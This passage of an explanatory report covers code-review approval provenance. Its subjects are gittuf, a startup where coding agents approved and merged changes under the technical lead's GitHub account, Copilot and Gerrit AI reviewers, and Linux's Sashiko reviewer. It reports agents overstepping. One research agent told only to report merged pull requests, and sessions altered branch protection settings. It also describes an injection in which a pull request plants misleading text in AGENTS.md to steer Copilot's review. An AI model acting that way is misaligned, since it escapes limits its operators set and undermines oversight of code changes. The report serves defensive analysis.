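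gittuf extends the idea. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, designed it for a situation in which any developer, any bot or the platform itself may be malicious. They consider three threats: someone weakens the rules, someone tampers with the record of activity, or the platform accepts changes that break the rules. They leave out weaknesses in the cryptography. They also leave out a platform that simply withholds new changes, because developers who talk to one another by email or chat would soon notice.

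The tool adds three kinds of signed data to the repository:

- **Policy:** The project's owners list which keys may change which branches, tags and files, and how many of them must agree. The owners can require several signatures to change the policy itself. They can also let a team leader decide who may edit one folder, without giving that person power over the rest.
- **Log:** Whoever pushes a change adds a signed entry with the name of the branch or tag and the commit it now points to. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can quietly remove or reorder old entries.
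- **Approvals:** A reviewer signs an in-toto statement that approves a change before it happens.

### An approval in gittuf, step by step

Suppose the policy for `main` requires signatures from two of Leif, Asha and their colleague Carol. The branch is at commit A, and Leif wants to merge a change.

1. Asha reads the change and signs an approval. It contains the branch's name, its current commit (A) and the hash of the files as they will be after the merge.
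2. gittuf adds an entry to the log for the approval.
3. Leif merges the change, which creates commit B. He pushes it with a signed log entry stating that `main` now points to B.
4. Nadia downloads the repository. Her copy of gittuf finds the policy that was in force when Leif pushed.
5. It checks Leif's signature on the log entry and Asha's on the approval, and confirms that they are two different people on the list.
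6. It checks that `main` was at A before the push, and that the files in B match the hash Asha approved.

If Leif adds a line after Asha signs, the files no longer match her approval. If he tries to use it on another branch, the branch name doesn't match. He also can't use it later to return `main` to this state, because the branch will no longer be at A. gittuf uses the hash of the files instead of the commit's ID because the ID depends on details such as the time of the merge, which Asha can't know in advance.

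When Nadia's check fails, gittuf can repair the branch if she has permission to push. It marks the bad entry as revoked and adds a new commit that restores the last valid files. It also revokes any later changes to that branch because they build on the bad one. Their authors must resubmit them.

Removing a key from the policy doesn't invalidate work signed with it earlier, because gittuf checks each entry against the policy in force at that point in the log.

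### What gittuf costs and what it leaves open

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the costs on two busy projects: Git itself and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. They created log entries for past pushes and merges. For Kubernetes, they also wrote 30 rules about files and included more than 2,400 contributors' keys. The extra data increased the size of the repositories by between 0.7% and 3.6%. The time to check a history depended mostly on whether there were rules about files:

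| Pushes to check | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rules | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 100 | 0.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.5 seconds | 22 seconds | 413 seconds |

A developer who fetches ten pushes would barely notice the delay, but checking 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes with file rules takes about seven minutes.

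The paper also examines seven past attacks and concludes, from gittuf's design rather than from replaying the attacks, that gittuf can protect against all of them. The argument is convincing for cases like the 2021 PHP attack, in which an intruder on the project's server added two commits in the names of well-known developers. The intruder controlled the server but apparently not the developers' keys. The protection also depends on people running the check. In the tj-actions case, projects using the add-on would have had to verify its tags before running it.

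A project gets gittuf's full protection only if every contributor uses it, because pushes by people who don't use it don't create log entries. New users also need a trustworthy copy of the owners' first keys. If they accept whatever keys the platform sends the first time, a malicious platform can send its own.

gittuf identifies both people and bots by their keys or Sigstore identities, so Yelgundhalli and colleagues go too far when they write that signatures let an auditor "unequivocally identify the user who committed code". If `main` requires two signatures and its list includes both Leif's key and the key of an AI reviewer that Leif runs, Leif can provide both signatures himself. SLSA's drafters worried about this attack with a robot account, and gittuf can't detect it. The owners have to know who controls each key, and they can keep agents' keys off the list for `main` if they want two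 human signatures.

gittuf remains uncommon in everyday work, although OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* announced its promotion to the second stage of that foundation's process for new security projects. At the time of the paper, a few open-source projects used it, including gittuf itself, and the financial data company Bloomberg was testing it.

The main practical obstacle is that many developers approve and merge changes on GitHub's website, where they don't use their own keys. gittuf's developers offer an app that copies approvals from GitHub into signed records. The app can only record what GitHub reports, so GitHub could presumably invent an approval if it were dishonest. GitHub also performs the merge, and it has no key in the project's policy. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* proposes giving GitHub such a key, so that it could sign a log entry each time a logged-in user clicks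 the merge button. Users would then have signed evidence that GitHub moved the branch, but would still have to trust GitHub about who clicked.

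## Agent approvals under a person's account at Bashi AI

GitHub's records can correctly show which account approved a change without showing who decided to approve it. In September 2026, AI agents at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, were approving and merging code through the GitHub account of the technical lead, Adam Manji. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' work. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports that all 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

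### What the approvals were for

Bashi's software analyses confidential financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so Bashi began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' (AICPA) *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). One of them, CC8.1, is that a company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way.

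Auditors also look for separation of duties, meaning that no one person can carry out a sensitive process alone. For software changes, this means that nobody can approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. CC8.1 doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi chose to offer such reviews as its evidence. It set GitHub to block any pull request into the main or production branch until an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. GitHub cancelled an approval if someone pushed new commits after it.

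The rule compares accounts, so it separates duties only if different accounts mean different people, an assumption it shares with SLSA's two-party rule.

### How an agent's approval became Manji's

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed pull requests and relayed approvals, and another coordinated the work and ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, and the two engineers' sessions used theirs. The shared login also gave sessions control of the repository's protection settings, which they changed several times.

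A change from one of the engineers typically went like this:

1. The engineer, usually with an agent's help, wrote the change and opened a pull request.
2. Manji's reviewing session examined the change.
3. The session confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest version and submitted an approval through Manji's account. It usually did this with a script.
4. The coordinating session merged the pull request, also through Manji's account.

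GitHub listed the engineer as author and Manji as the person who approved and merged the change. The record would have looked the same if Manji had spent an hour reading the code and clicked both buttons himself.

### Matching GitHub's records to the transcripts

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July 2026, when it created the repository, and 16 October. The reviews, merges, commits and test results came from GitHub, and the transcripts came from about 2,240 session files on Manji's computer. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so they went back only to 14 September. They still cover what Manji calls the gated phase, which began when the team started working under the approval rule on 28 September.

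Manji searched the transcripts for every form of command that approves or merges a pull request, including the company's own scripts. He then matched each command to the approval or merge that followed on GitHub, allowing up to ten minutes after a direct command and up to four hours after a script that waits for tests.

To test the method, Manji read the transcripts for a random sample of 15 matched approvals and 15 matched merges. The match was correct for all 15 approvals and 14 of the merges. In the remaining case, the matched command had stopped before finishing and a later agent command had performed the merge, so an agent was still responsible. Fifteen is a small sample, though, and finding no errors in it is compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%. A correct match also shows only that an agent issued the command, not whether a person had told it to.

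Manji also checked whether merges had followed the approval rule, instead of assuming GitHub had enforced it. For each one, he tested whether another account had approved the exact final commit and the required tests had passed on it before the merge. All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October met both conditions. In the preceding five days, while the team was introducing the rule and dealing with a security problem, only 41 of 59 merges did.

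Six of the ten merges into other branches after 3 October also failed the test, all in one episode. Agents had built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes. On 14 October the coordinating session merged the upper seven down the chain in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the approvals were for earlier versions than the ones the agent merged. Tests on the merged versions started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges and passed.

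These merges broke no rule, because the rule covered only the main and production branches, and the engineer approved the combined change again before it reached main. But the agent had planned and carried out the seven merges itself, while GitHub's history attributes them to the technical lead.

### Whose approval each merge rested on

The 263 merges into the main branch divide as follows:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
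|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's account, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's account, with a label crediting an agent | 57 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such label | 14 |

The last two rows add up to the 71 cases. In 57 of them, an agent wrote or helped write the change and another agent submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work.

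In the whole gated phase, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding the dependency bot's, and an agent session submitted the approval every time. Manji found no approval from his account in that phase that he had submitted by hand.

Still, the figures don't prove that nobody judged the 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and he left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 approvals.

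By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to look there and to read the approvals as his own, but no auditor has yet given a verdict on them.

### Which source shows each step

Manji sets out how much the evidence can establish about a change that his account approved and merged in the gated phase:

| Step | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
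| Preparing the change | Labels crediting an agent; the command that opened the pull request | How much of it an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | The session's review in the transcript; the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub's record of the account; the transcript of the session | Nothing |
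| Merging | GitHub's record of the account; the transcript of the session or script | On whose instruction |

The evidence about who prepared a change is incomplete because agents and engineers applied the labels inconsistently. Of the 786 pull requests, 229 credited an agent. Another 428 came from Manji's account without a label, and he inferred that agents had opened these too. He could test this where transcripts existed, and they contained the command that opened the pull request in 330 of 342 cases.

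A transcript shows what the session's model examined during the review, but Manji could have read the same change in another window without leaving a trace. Submitting the approval is the best documented step, because GitHub records which account submitted it and the transcript records which session did.

The source of the merges is nearly as clear. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges in the gated phase. Sessions issued the command or ran a merge script for 262 of these, and set 24 more to merge automatically once GitHub's conditions were met. Another 24 came from one-off agent scripts, and Manji found no command for the last seven.

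There is no record of who or what made the decision, which is the step that separation of duties is meant to control. Signing the approvals, as gittuf does, would not have established this if the sessions could use Manji's signing key as freely as they used his login.

### What the engineers said about reviewing

The other 192 merges can't be treated as a human-approved contrast to the 71. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he asked both engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, how they reviewed.

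E1 uses agents that read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings, reads the text that will appear under E1's name, and decides whether to approve. E1 gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line, and E2 gave it 4. E2 concentrates on the tests the agent wrote and on needlessly complicated code.

E1's approvals therefore include a human decision, by E1's own account, although agents do much of the reading. Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. Both engineers said their reviews made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. In one case, a test that had passed in the automated checks failed three of the five times E1 ran it.

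Neither engineer could reliably tell whether a colleague or a colleague's agent had prepared a pull request. E1 rated their knowledge of this 2 out of 5 and relied on clues such as a "(via Claude)" tag. E2 rated theirs 3.

GitHub's record also omitted part of a person's decision. On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. E1 later opened a separate pull request to fix one of the two changes.

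E1 could have avoided this by choosing "Request changes", because a condition typed into an approval does not block a merge. If a project requires pull requests, "Request changes" blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

These accounts come from two people who were answering their manager's questions. The rest of the study has a similar weakness, since Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. He won't release the transcripts, which are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the matching. But the main finding is embarrassing for him, so he had more reason to play it down than to exaggerate it. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it covers one repository at one company, with only two weeks under full enforcement.

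### Who merges and who decides in public projects

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, a much larger study, Chung and Hassan (2026) had already encountered the difference between carrying out a merge and deciding on it. They analysed 29,585 completed pull requests from public projects that used five AI coding tools. More than 90% dated from the second and third quarters of 2025. For each pull request, they identified the account that made the first commit and the account that merged the change, and classified each as human or agent.

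Automated accounts carried out 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of these, so the automated account was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, or a person may have set the project up in advance to merge anything that passed its tests, and GitHub's event log looks the same in both cases. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided on alone, and conclude that authority to merge remained almost entirely human.

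The Bashi study casts doubt on that conclusion. Chung and Hassan counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and counted every other account as human. That test would have counted every merge that sessions made through Manji's account as human. The 21 cases are an upper limit only for agents that use recognisable accounts, and nobody knows how many other agents were working through people's logins.

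The same problem may affect their finding that people started more than 95% of the pull requests associated with OpenAI's tools, because Codex commits under the developer's login.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines whether developers merge more work after a model upgrade. It has a similar limit, because its data can't show whether a person or a script merged the work.

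Missing records can also mislead, by hiding reviews that took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, but notes that maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. So a change with no recorded review may have had more careful human review than one of Bashi's formally approved changes, which may have had none.

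### Separating people's approvals from agents'

Telling agents what they may not do was unreliable at Bashi. In August, Manji started a research agent and explicitly told it to report and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a third, which he discovered only later through a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections he wrote for agents over the following months, 35 existed only as text. He therefore recommends controls that GitHub can enforce.

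The first is to give each agent its own account, so that GitHub's records distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Manji cites another project that made this change in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Separate accounts aren't enough, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. Some AI reviewers' approvals can also count towards the number a project requires. Copilot's can if the project turns the option on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

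Manji's answer is to require approval from a human code owner. On GitHub, a project can keep a file that names the people responsible for each part of the code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that blocks a change to any of those parts until its owner approves. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. The file has to cover all the code, since the setting doesn't block changes to parts without an owner.

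The code-owner rule works only if agents also lose access to people's logins. If Bashi had named Manji as a code owner and let the agent sessions keep using his login, all 71 approvals would have satisfied the new rule too.

Giving agents separate accounts could weaken the separation of duties in one respect. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so when Manji's agents opened 185 of them through his account, an engineer's account had to approve them. If the agents had used their own accounts, Manji could have approved the pull requests himself, and one person would have both ordered the work and accepted it. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count towards the required approvals. Bashi would need an equivalent rule for Claude Code.

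### Recording the decision

Manji also proposes recording who made each decision and the session through which it reached GitHub. Similarly, respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, valued code provenance and clear statements of ownership more when a pull request came from an AI.

A record that an agent can write itself is weak evidence, like the text of a hop in an HDP token. Records that software writes about its own work can also be wrong by mistake. On 1 October, Bashi's merge script read the wrong status from GitHub and merged four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth's had not started. The company's change log, which agents helped to write, listed all four as passing. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports a related problem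 from another project, where AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the account of how the agent made its decisions.

The person therefore has to send the decision through a channel that agents can't use. Manji's example is an approval that the person submits from an account no agent can access. This would have shown who accepted each of the 71 changes, but not how much of the code that person had read. Manji suggests that teams state what an approval means. On E1's account, it means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.

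Requiring a deliberate human approval for every change takes more of people's time as agents produce more code. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day by September. In response, the Claude Code team no longer requires human approval for every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that automated reviewers examine each pull request, and a classifier then sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two, depending on the risk. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

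That policy may not catch enough mistakes, but it doesn't present an agent's approval as a person's. Bashi could have adopted a similar policy, since CC8.1 let it choose its evidence.

Bashi adopted only one measure from Manji's checklist during the study. Its merge tools now read the result of the specific required test. Separate agent accounts, human code owners and independent decision records were untested. Three days after the study ended, agents were still working through Manji's account. He planned to introduce separate accounts and the code-owner rule before the auditor tested the company's controls, and to disclose the agents' approvals in the system description the company gives the auditor.

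## AI reviewers with their own accounts on GitHub and Gerrit

Bashi's agents approved code in Adam Manji's name because they had no accounts of their own. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, has its own account, so its comments and approvals appear under Copilot's name. Gerrit, a code review system that Google started and that large projects such as Android use, has had a mark for AI-generated comments and votes since November 2026. The mark can appear on any account's work.

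### How Copilot's approvals count

Developers request a review from Copilot through the same menu they use for human reviewers, and usually get it in under 30 seconds, according to GitHub's guide. By default, Copilot submits a "comment" review, which doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. On 1 September 2026, GitHub introduced Copilot approvals that do count. Every Copilot review now also includes an "approval assessment" of whether the change is ready, but the assessment alone doesn't affect the merge rules.

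Approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels:

| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on or off everywhere, turn them on for chosen repositories, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

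Suppose a shop's repository requires one approval and lets Copilot approve changes to the `docs` folder but not to the payment code. Leif corrects a page in `docs`, Copilot approves, and Leif can merge without waiting for Asha. If he pushes another commit before merging, GitHub cancels the approval. Copilot reviews the new version only if Leif asks again or an administrator has turned on automatic reviews of new pushes.

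The feature is still in public preview, and GitHub warns that it may change.

### What can change behind Copilot's name

A Copilot approval shows that GitHub's service produced the verdict, which is more than GitHub could show about the 71 approvals at Bashi. But the reviewer behind the account name can vary, because a developer can choose between two levels of effort before requesting a review. "Lite" looks for glaring problems, while "Balanced" uses a model with stronger reasoning to examine complicated or security-sensitive code. Leif can therefore choose Lite for his own change, and the guide doesn't limit approvals to Balanced reviews.

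A project can also give the reviewer instructions through files in its repository. Copilot reads `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and `AGENTS.md`, as well as files written for other companies' agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md`. It reads them from the branch that contains the proposed change, not the branch that the change will be merged into. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets someone who opens a pull request change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it.

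An attacker could exploit this with text less obvious than "approve this". GitHub suggests using `AGENTS.md` to explain which patterns in the code are intentional. A pull request could remove a permission check and add a line to `AGENTS.md` saying that the project deliberately leaves such checks to another component. Copilot might still detect the deception, but it would read the attacker's explanation as guidance from the project.

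Administrators can reduce this risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve. This works if GitHub doesn't count Copilot's approval on a pull request that changes any of those files, even when the rest of the change is in a permitted folder.

In June, GitHub (2026) also let administrators exclude paths from what Copilot code review can see, for example to keep confidential files from it. An administrator who does this should also stop Copilot from approving changes to those paths or changes that depend heavily on them.

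Each Copilot review links to a session log, where an auditor can see which tools Copilot called. Individual comments also list any outside data source or stored set of instructions that Copilot used to generate them. With the log and the commit, Nadia can reconstruct much of what influenced a verdict, though she depends on GitHub for the log.

### When Copilot reviews Copilot

GitHub's coding agent and AI reviewer use separate accounts. In August 2026, GitHub extended the reviewer to pull requests written by bots. This includes a full review of the coding agent's work when a project requests reviews automatically. Previously, the reviewer gave those changes only a limited review. GitHub also removed the reviewer's limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

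A developer can click "Fix with Copilot" on one of the reviewer's comments to have the coding agent make the change. The reviewer may then review code that it suggested.

Leif's own approval doesn't count if he asked the coding agent for the change. GitHub's instructions require "someone else" to approve it, but they predate Copilot's approvals, and the September announcement makes no exception for pull requests by GitHub's own agent. If GitHub counts the Copilot reviewer's approval on these pull requests, a project that requires one approval could merge the change with Copilot as both author and approver, even though GitHub wouldn't count the approval of Leif, the only person involved. A project that uses both the coding agent and the reviewer should test for this before turning approvals on.

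If a second party is required to stop a single person or organisation from getting a change in alone, Copilot's coding agent and reviewer accounts count as one party, because GitHub controls both services. Someone who can edit the project's instruction files may also be able to influence both, and the reviewer uses the coding agent's setup file by default.

The other purpose is to catch mistakes. Here a second Copilot session does add something, since it examines the finished change in a separate environment and doesn't have to defend the choices that led to it. How much it adds depends on whether it tends to miss the mistakes that the first session makes:

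P(flaw gets through) = P(author makes a flaw) × P(reviewer misses it, given that this author made it)

Suppose the coding agent leaves a serious flaw in 10 of every 100 changes, and the reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws overall. If it misses the agent's flaws at the same rate, two flawed changes get through. If both run on the same model and the reviewer misses 70% of the agent's flaws, seven get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's average score on a benchmark of bugs written by people is a poor guide to how well it checks its own model's work. A project could estimate how many of the agent's flaws the reviewer misses by running it on the original versions of the agent's changes in which people had found flaws.

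Because Copilot uses several models, the author and reviewer may share one on Monday and not on Tuesday. Using a reviewer from another vendor removes some of the shared weaknesses but not all of them:

| What goes wrong | Copilot writes, Copilot reviews | Copilot writes, another vendor's AI reviews | Copilot writes, Asha reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder takes over GitHub's AI service | Both are affected | Only the author is affected | Only the author is affected |
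| The author's model doesn't recognise a type of flaw | The reviewer probably misses it too | The reviewer may miss it too, since models often learn from similar data | Asha may catch it |
| Someone slips a false explanation into the instruction files | Both may believe it | Both may believe it, if both read the files | Asha may know that it is false |

Two Copilot accounts can each check the code, but they shouldn't count as two parties under a rule meant to separate duties. SLSA's highest source level avoids this problem by counting only people.

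### Gerrit's AI mark and AI permission

Gerrit reviewers vote on a change with numbers. Under the usual settings, +2 on the Code-Review label approves the change and −2 blocks it, while +1 and −1 express an opinion. Gerrit's first AI feature, in version 3.13, was a button that produces a prompt for a developer to paste into a language model. Alex (2026), an administrator, wrote in *Disable AI Review Prompt button?* that their organisation banned AI and that they couldn't find a way to turn the button off. One of their developers wrote a script to hide it. Milanesio announced that version 3.14 added AI reviews to Gerrit's own review screen and let administrators connect the language model of their choice.

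Version 3.15 followed in November 2026. Nesbitt reports that it can mark comments and votes as AI-generated through an `is_ai` field, and that readers see an icon beside those marked. It also changed the AI Review permission.

The permission controls who may use Gerrit's built-in AI features, according to Gerrit's access control guide. Despite its name, it doesn't control which accounts may post AI-generated reviews. The reason for it, according to minutes from June published by Gerrit (2026), is that large organisations in critical sectors wanted control over what data their staff share with AI. The new version denies access unless a rule grants it, but Gerrit comes with a rule that grants it to every registered user. Administrators who want tighter control have to replace that rule, because if they only add a line beside it that denies access to one group, its members keep their access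 as registered users.

The mark is an optional yes-or-no field, `is_ai`, in Gerrit's definition of a comment. There is no accompanying field for the model, its instructions or its operator. Gerrit's code stores the mark separately from the comment's author, so Leif's account can have both marked and unmarked comments. The definition doesn't specify who sets the field, but the program that posts a comment normally fills in its optional fields. If that applies here, Gerrit's built-in agent could mark its own output, while an outside agent would have to set the field itself.

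An agent with Leif's login can almost certainly leave the mark off. The server would then receive an unmarked comment from Leif's account, as if he had typed it himself. Taking away Leif's AI Review permission wouldn't help, because an agent on his laptop doesn't need Gerrit's buttons. The icon is therefore useful evidence that AI wrote a comment, but a missing icon is hardly any evidence that a person did.

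Gerrit had a more informative format for automated reviews, called "robot comments", until version 3.13 removed it, according to Gerrit's list of releases. One such comment on OpenDev, a Gerrit site for open-source projects, includes the name of the program, the ID of the run and a link to it. The reviewer has its own account, `teim-ci`, whose status line names the person who operates it. The format would have suited AI reviewers well, since an auditor could have used the run ID to find the model and its instructions.

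### Accounts, labels and signatures compared

Other communities have found that self-declared labels are easy to leave off. PREreview is a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, which are papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed by a journal. In October 2026 it added an "AI-Supported Review" label to every review whose author had declared using AI (Sansing, 2026, *PREreview platform news, 30 October 2026*). Its staff still sometimes find reviews that appear to be AI-written although the author declared nothing (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). If readers think less of labelled reviews, authors who declare their AI use are at a disadvantage to those who don't. The Linux kernel has dropped its requirement for AI tags (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

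Even an honest reviewer may not know how to answer a yes-or-no question about AI. Andrews's *Human in the Middle* describes how the web consultancy Tag1 uses AI to draft an entire review as unpublished notes. A person then decides line by line what to publish under their own name, so some of the comments may be in the AI's words but reflect the person's judgement. PREreview now has an optional text box where reviewers can explain what they used AI for, which is more useful than Gerrit's single mark.

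A signature that anyone can check outside the platform, such as the in-toto review statements that gittuf stores, has different strengths:

| | Platform account | Self-declared label | Signature anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Copilot's approval on GitHub | Gerrit's AI mark | A review statement signed with the reviewer's key |
| Who supplies the evidence | The platform, from the login | Whoever posts the comment | Whoever can use the private key |
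| What a forger needs | Access to the account or the platform's records | Permission to post | The private key, or a way to get another key accepted |
| Can Nadia check it without trusting the platform? | No | No | Yes, if she knows whose key it is |
| Does it identify the model? | No | No | Only if the signer includes it, and then as the signer's claim |

A platform account is fairly strong evidence that a review came from Copilot, because GitHub runs both Copilot and the system that records its approval. It is weaker evidence for an outside company's reviewer, because GitHub can identify the account that logged in but not the program using it. GitHub signs the commits made by Copilot's coding agent, but Copilot's approvals, like everyone else's, are kept only in the platform's records.

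Gerrit has kept its review records in Git since version 3.0, so a project can copy them to another server. But the Gerrit server writes those records, so a copy shows only what that server recorded.

A project can give an AI reviewer its own account, have it mark its comments as AI-written, and have it sign a statement naming the commit, model and instructions. The account would let the platform enforce rules about the reviewer, the mark would help people reading the discussion, and the signature would let outsiders detect later changes to the statement.

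### Whether AI approvals should count

The best argument for letting AI approvals count is that people's approvals are often less meaningful than they look. If Copilot finds nothing wrong and Asha clicks "approve" without reading the code, the project has relied on Copilot's judgement but recorded Asha's. An approval in Copilot's name is a more accurate record, and the project can later compare the bugs in changes that Copilot approved with those in changes that people approved. Counting AI approvals also saves time on small changes and helps lone maintainers, who may have no colleague to ask. A project can start by allowing them only for low-risk files, then allow them for more files if the results are good.

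The argument against counting an AI reviewer's approval is that it can replace a person's. If a project requires one approval and Copilot can supply it, a change can be merged without Asha or anyone else reviewing it. An authentic approval from Copilot can still be wrong or manipulated. Asha also can't ask Copilot why it considered a risky line safe, because it can't see replies to its comments and doesn't answer them.

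A comment-only AI reviewer can read every line and rank problems by severity, but its verdict never satisfies a merge rule. Anthropic has described using such reviewers internally. This setup guarantees that a person decides only if the project also requires a person's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code team no longer requires that for every change.

Gerrit administrators can limit an account's votes so that it can flag a problem but neither approve nor block a change. Gerrit's guide suggests doing this for an automated testing account by restricting it to votes of −1 or 0 on Code-Review. The same limits would work for an AI reviewer with its own account.

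A project can require an AI reviewer's approval in addition to a person's. Gerrit's guide describes a separate label, Verified, for test results, and suggests that a project may let only the testing system vote +1 on it. Every merged change then has to pass the tests, but passing them doesn't replace a reviewer's approval. A project could create an AI-Review label in the same way, let only the AI reviewer's account vote on it, and require that vote as well as a person's +2. On GitHub, a project could require two approvals, one of them from a human code owner. Copilot could then supply the other, except on changes written by Copilot's own coding agent, which would need a second person or a reviewer from another vendor.

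## The dispute over Sashiko's reviews of the Linux kernel

GitHub and Gerrit can give an AI reviewer its own account, and a project's settings decide whether its approval counts. Linux kernel developers review most changes by email and record an approval as a line of text in the commit message. In May 2026, an AI system called Sashiko began sending such lines, and developers argued about whether a program can make the statement the line represents. They also disagreed about how far to trust a reviewer's name when the model behind it can change.

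### What Sashiko does

Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026. According to *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026), Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. The service used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google provided the computing power. The program that calls the model is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation. Its prompts started from a public collection by the developer Chris Mason.

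Sashiko reviews each patch several times from different angles, such as security, memory use and concurrency (what happens when parts of the kernel run at the same time). Gushchin later explained that a model that finds a memory leak tends to miss a locking error in the same code. Repeating the same review and combining the results also helps. Reviews used an average of about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per patch.

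At first, developers had to look up Sashiko's reviews on a website. Sashiko then began emailing reviews for subsystems (parts of the kernel) whose maintainers had asked for them.

### The test on 1,000 bugs

Kernel developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes:" line that names the commit that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without leaving out the difficult ones, and Sashiko found 53% of them, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the improvement to better models, better prompts and changes to the review stages.

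Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. But the sample could only include bugs they had missed, because a bug caught in review never gets into the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" line. The test shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that people miss, but it can't show which is the better reviewer overall because it doesn't measure how often Sashiko would miss bugs that people catch.

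A perfect score is probably impossible, since some of the bugs, such as certain performance problems, are very hard to see by reading the code. With 1,000 bugs, the margin of error from sampling is about three percentage points either way. Gushchin doesn't say whether the developers improved the prompts using the same bugs, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If they did, Sashiko might do worse on new bugs.

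The score also leaves out false alarms. Gushchin read some of the reviews and judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. He asked for a set of commits that experts had confirmed to be free of bugs, so that someone could measure false alarms properly.

### What a Reviewed-by line means

If Asha is satisfied with Leif's patch, she replies to his email with a line such as "Reviewed-by: Asha", followed by her email address. Leif adds the line to the next version of the patch, or a maintainer's software collects it from the mailing list, and it becomes a permanent part of the commit message. Like any trailer, the line is plain text, so anyone who doubts it has to find Asha's original email.

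The kernel's documentation defines what Asha's Reviewed-by tag means. The definition is written in the first person and begins "By offering my Reviewed-by: tag, I state that". The reviewer states that they have carried out a technical review, told the author about any problems, and believe the change is worthwhile and free of known serious issues. They do not guarantee that the code works. The documentation calls the tag "a statement of opinion", and until May 2026 it allowed "any interested reviewer" who had done the work to offer one.

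Some subsystems rely on Reviewed-by lines to enforce their rules. Jani Nikula, who works on the kernel's graphics code, explained that parts of that subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a change before anyone can add it. A Reviewed-by line is one way to show this. If a program's Reviewed-by line counted, one person could meet the rule alone.

### The argument in May 2026

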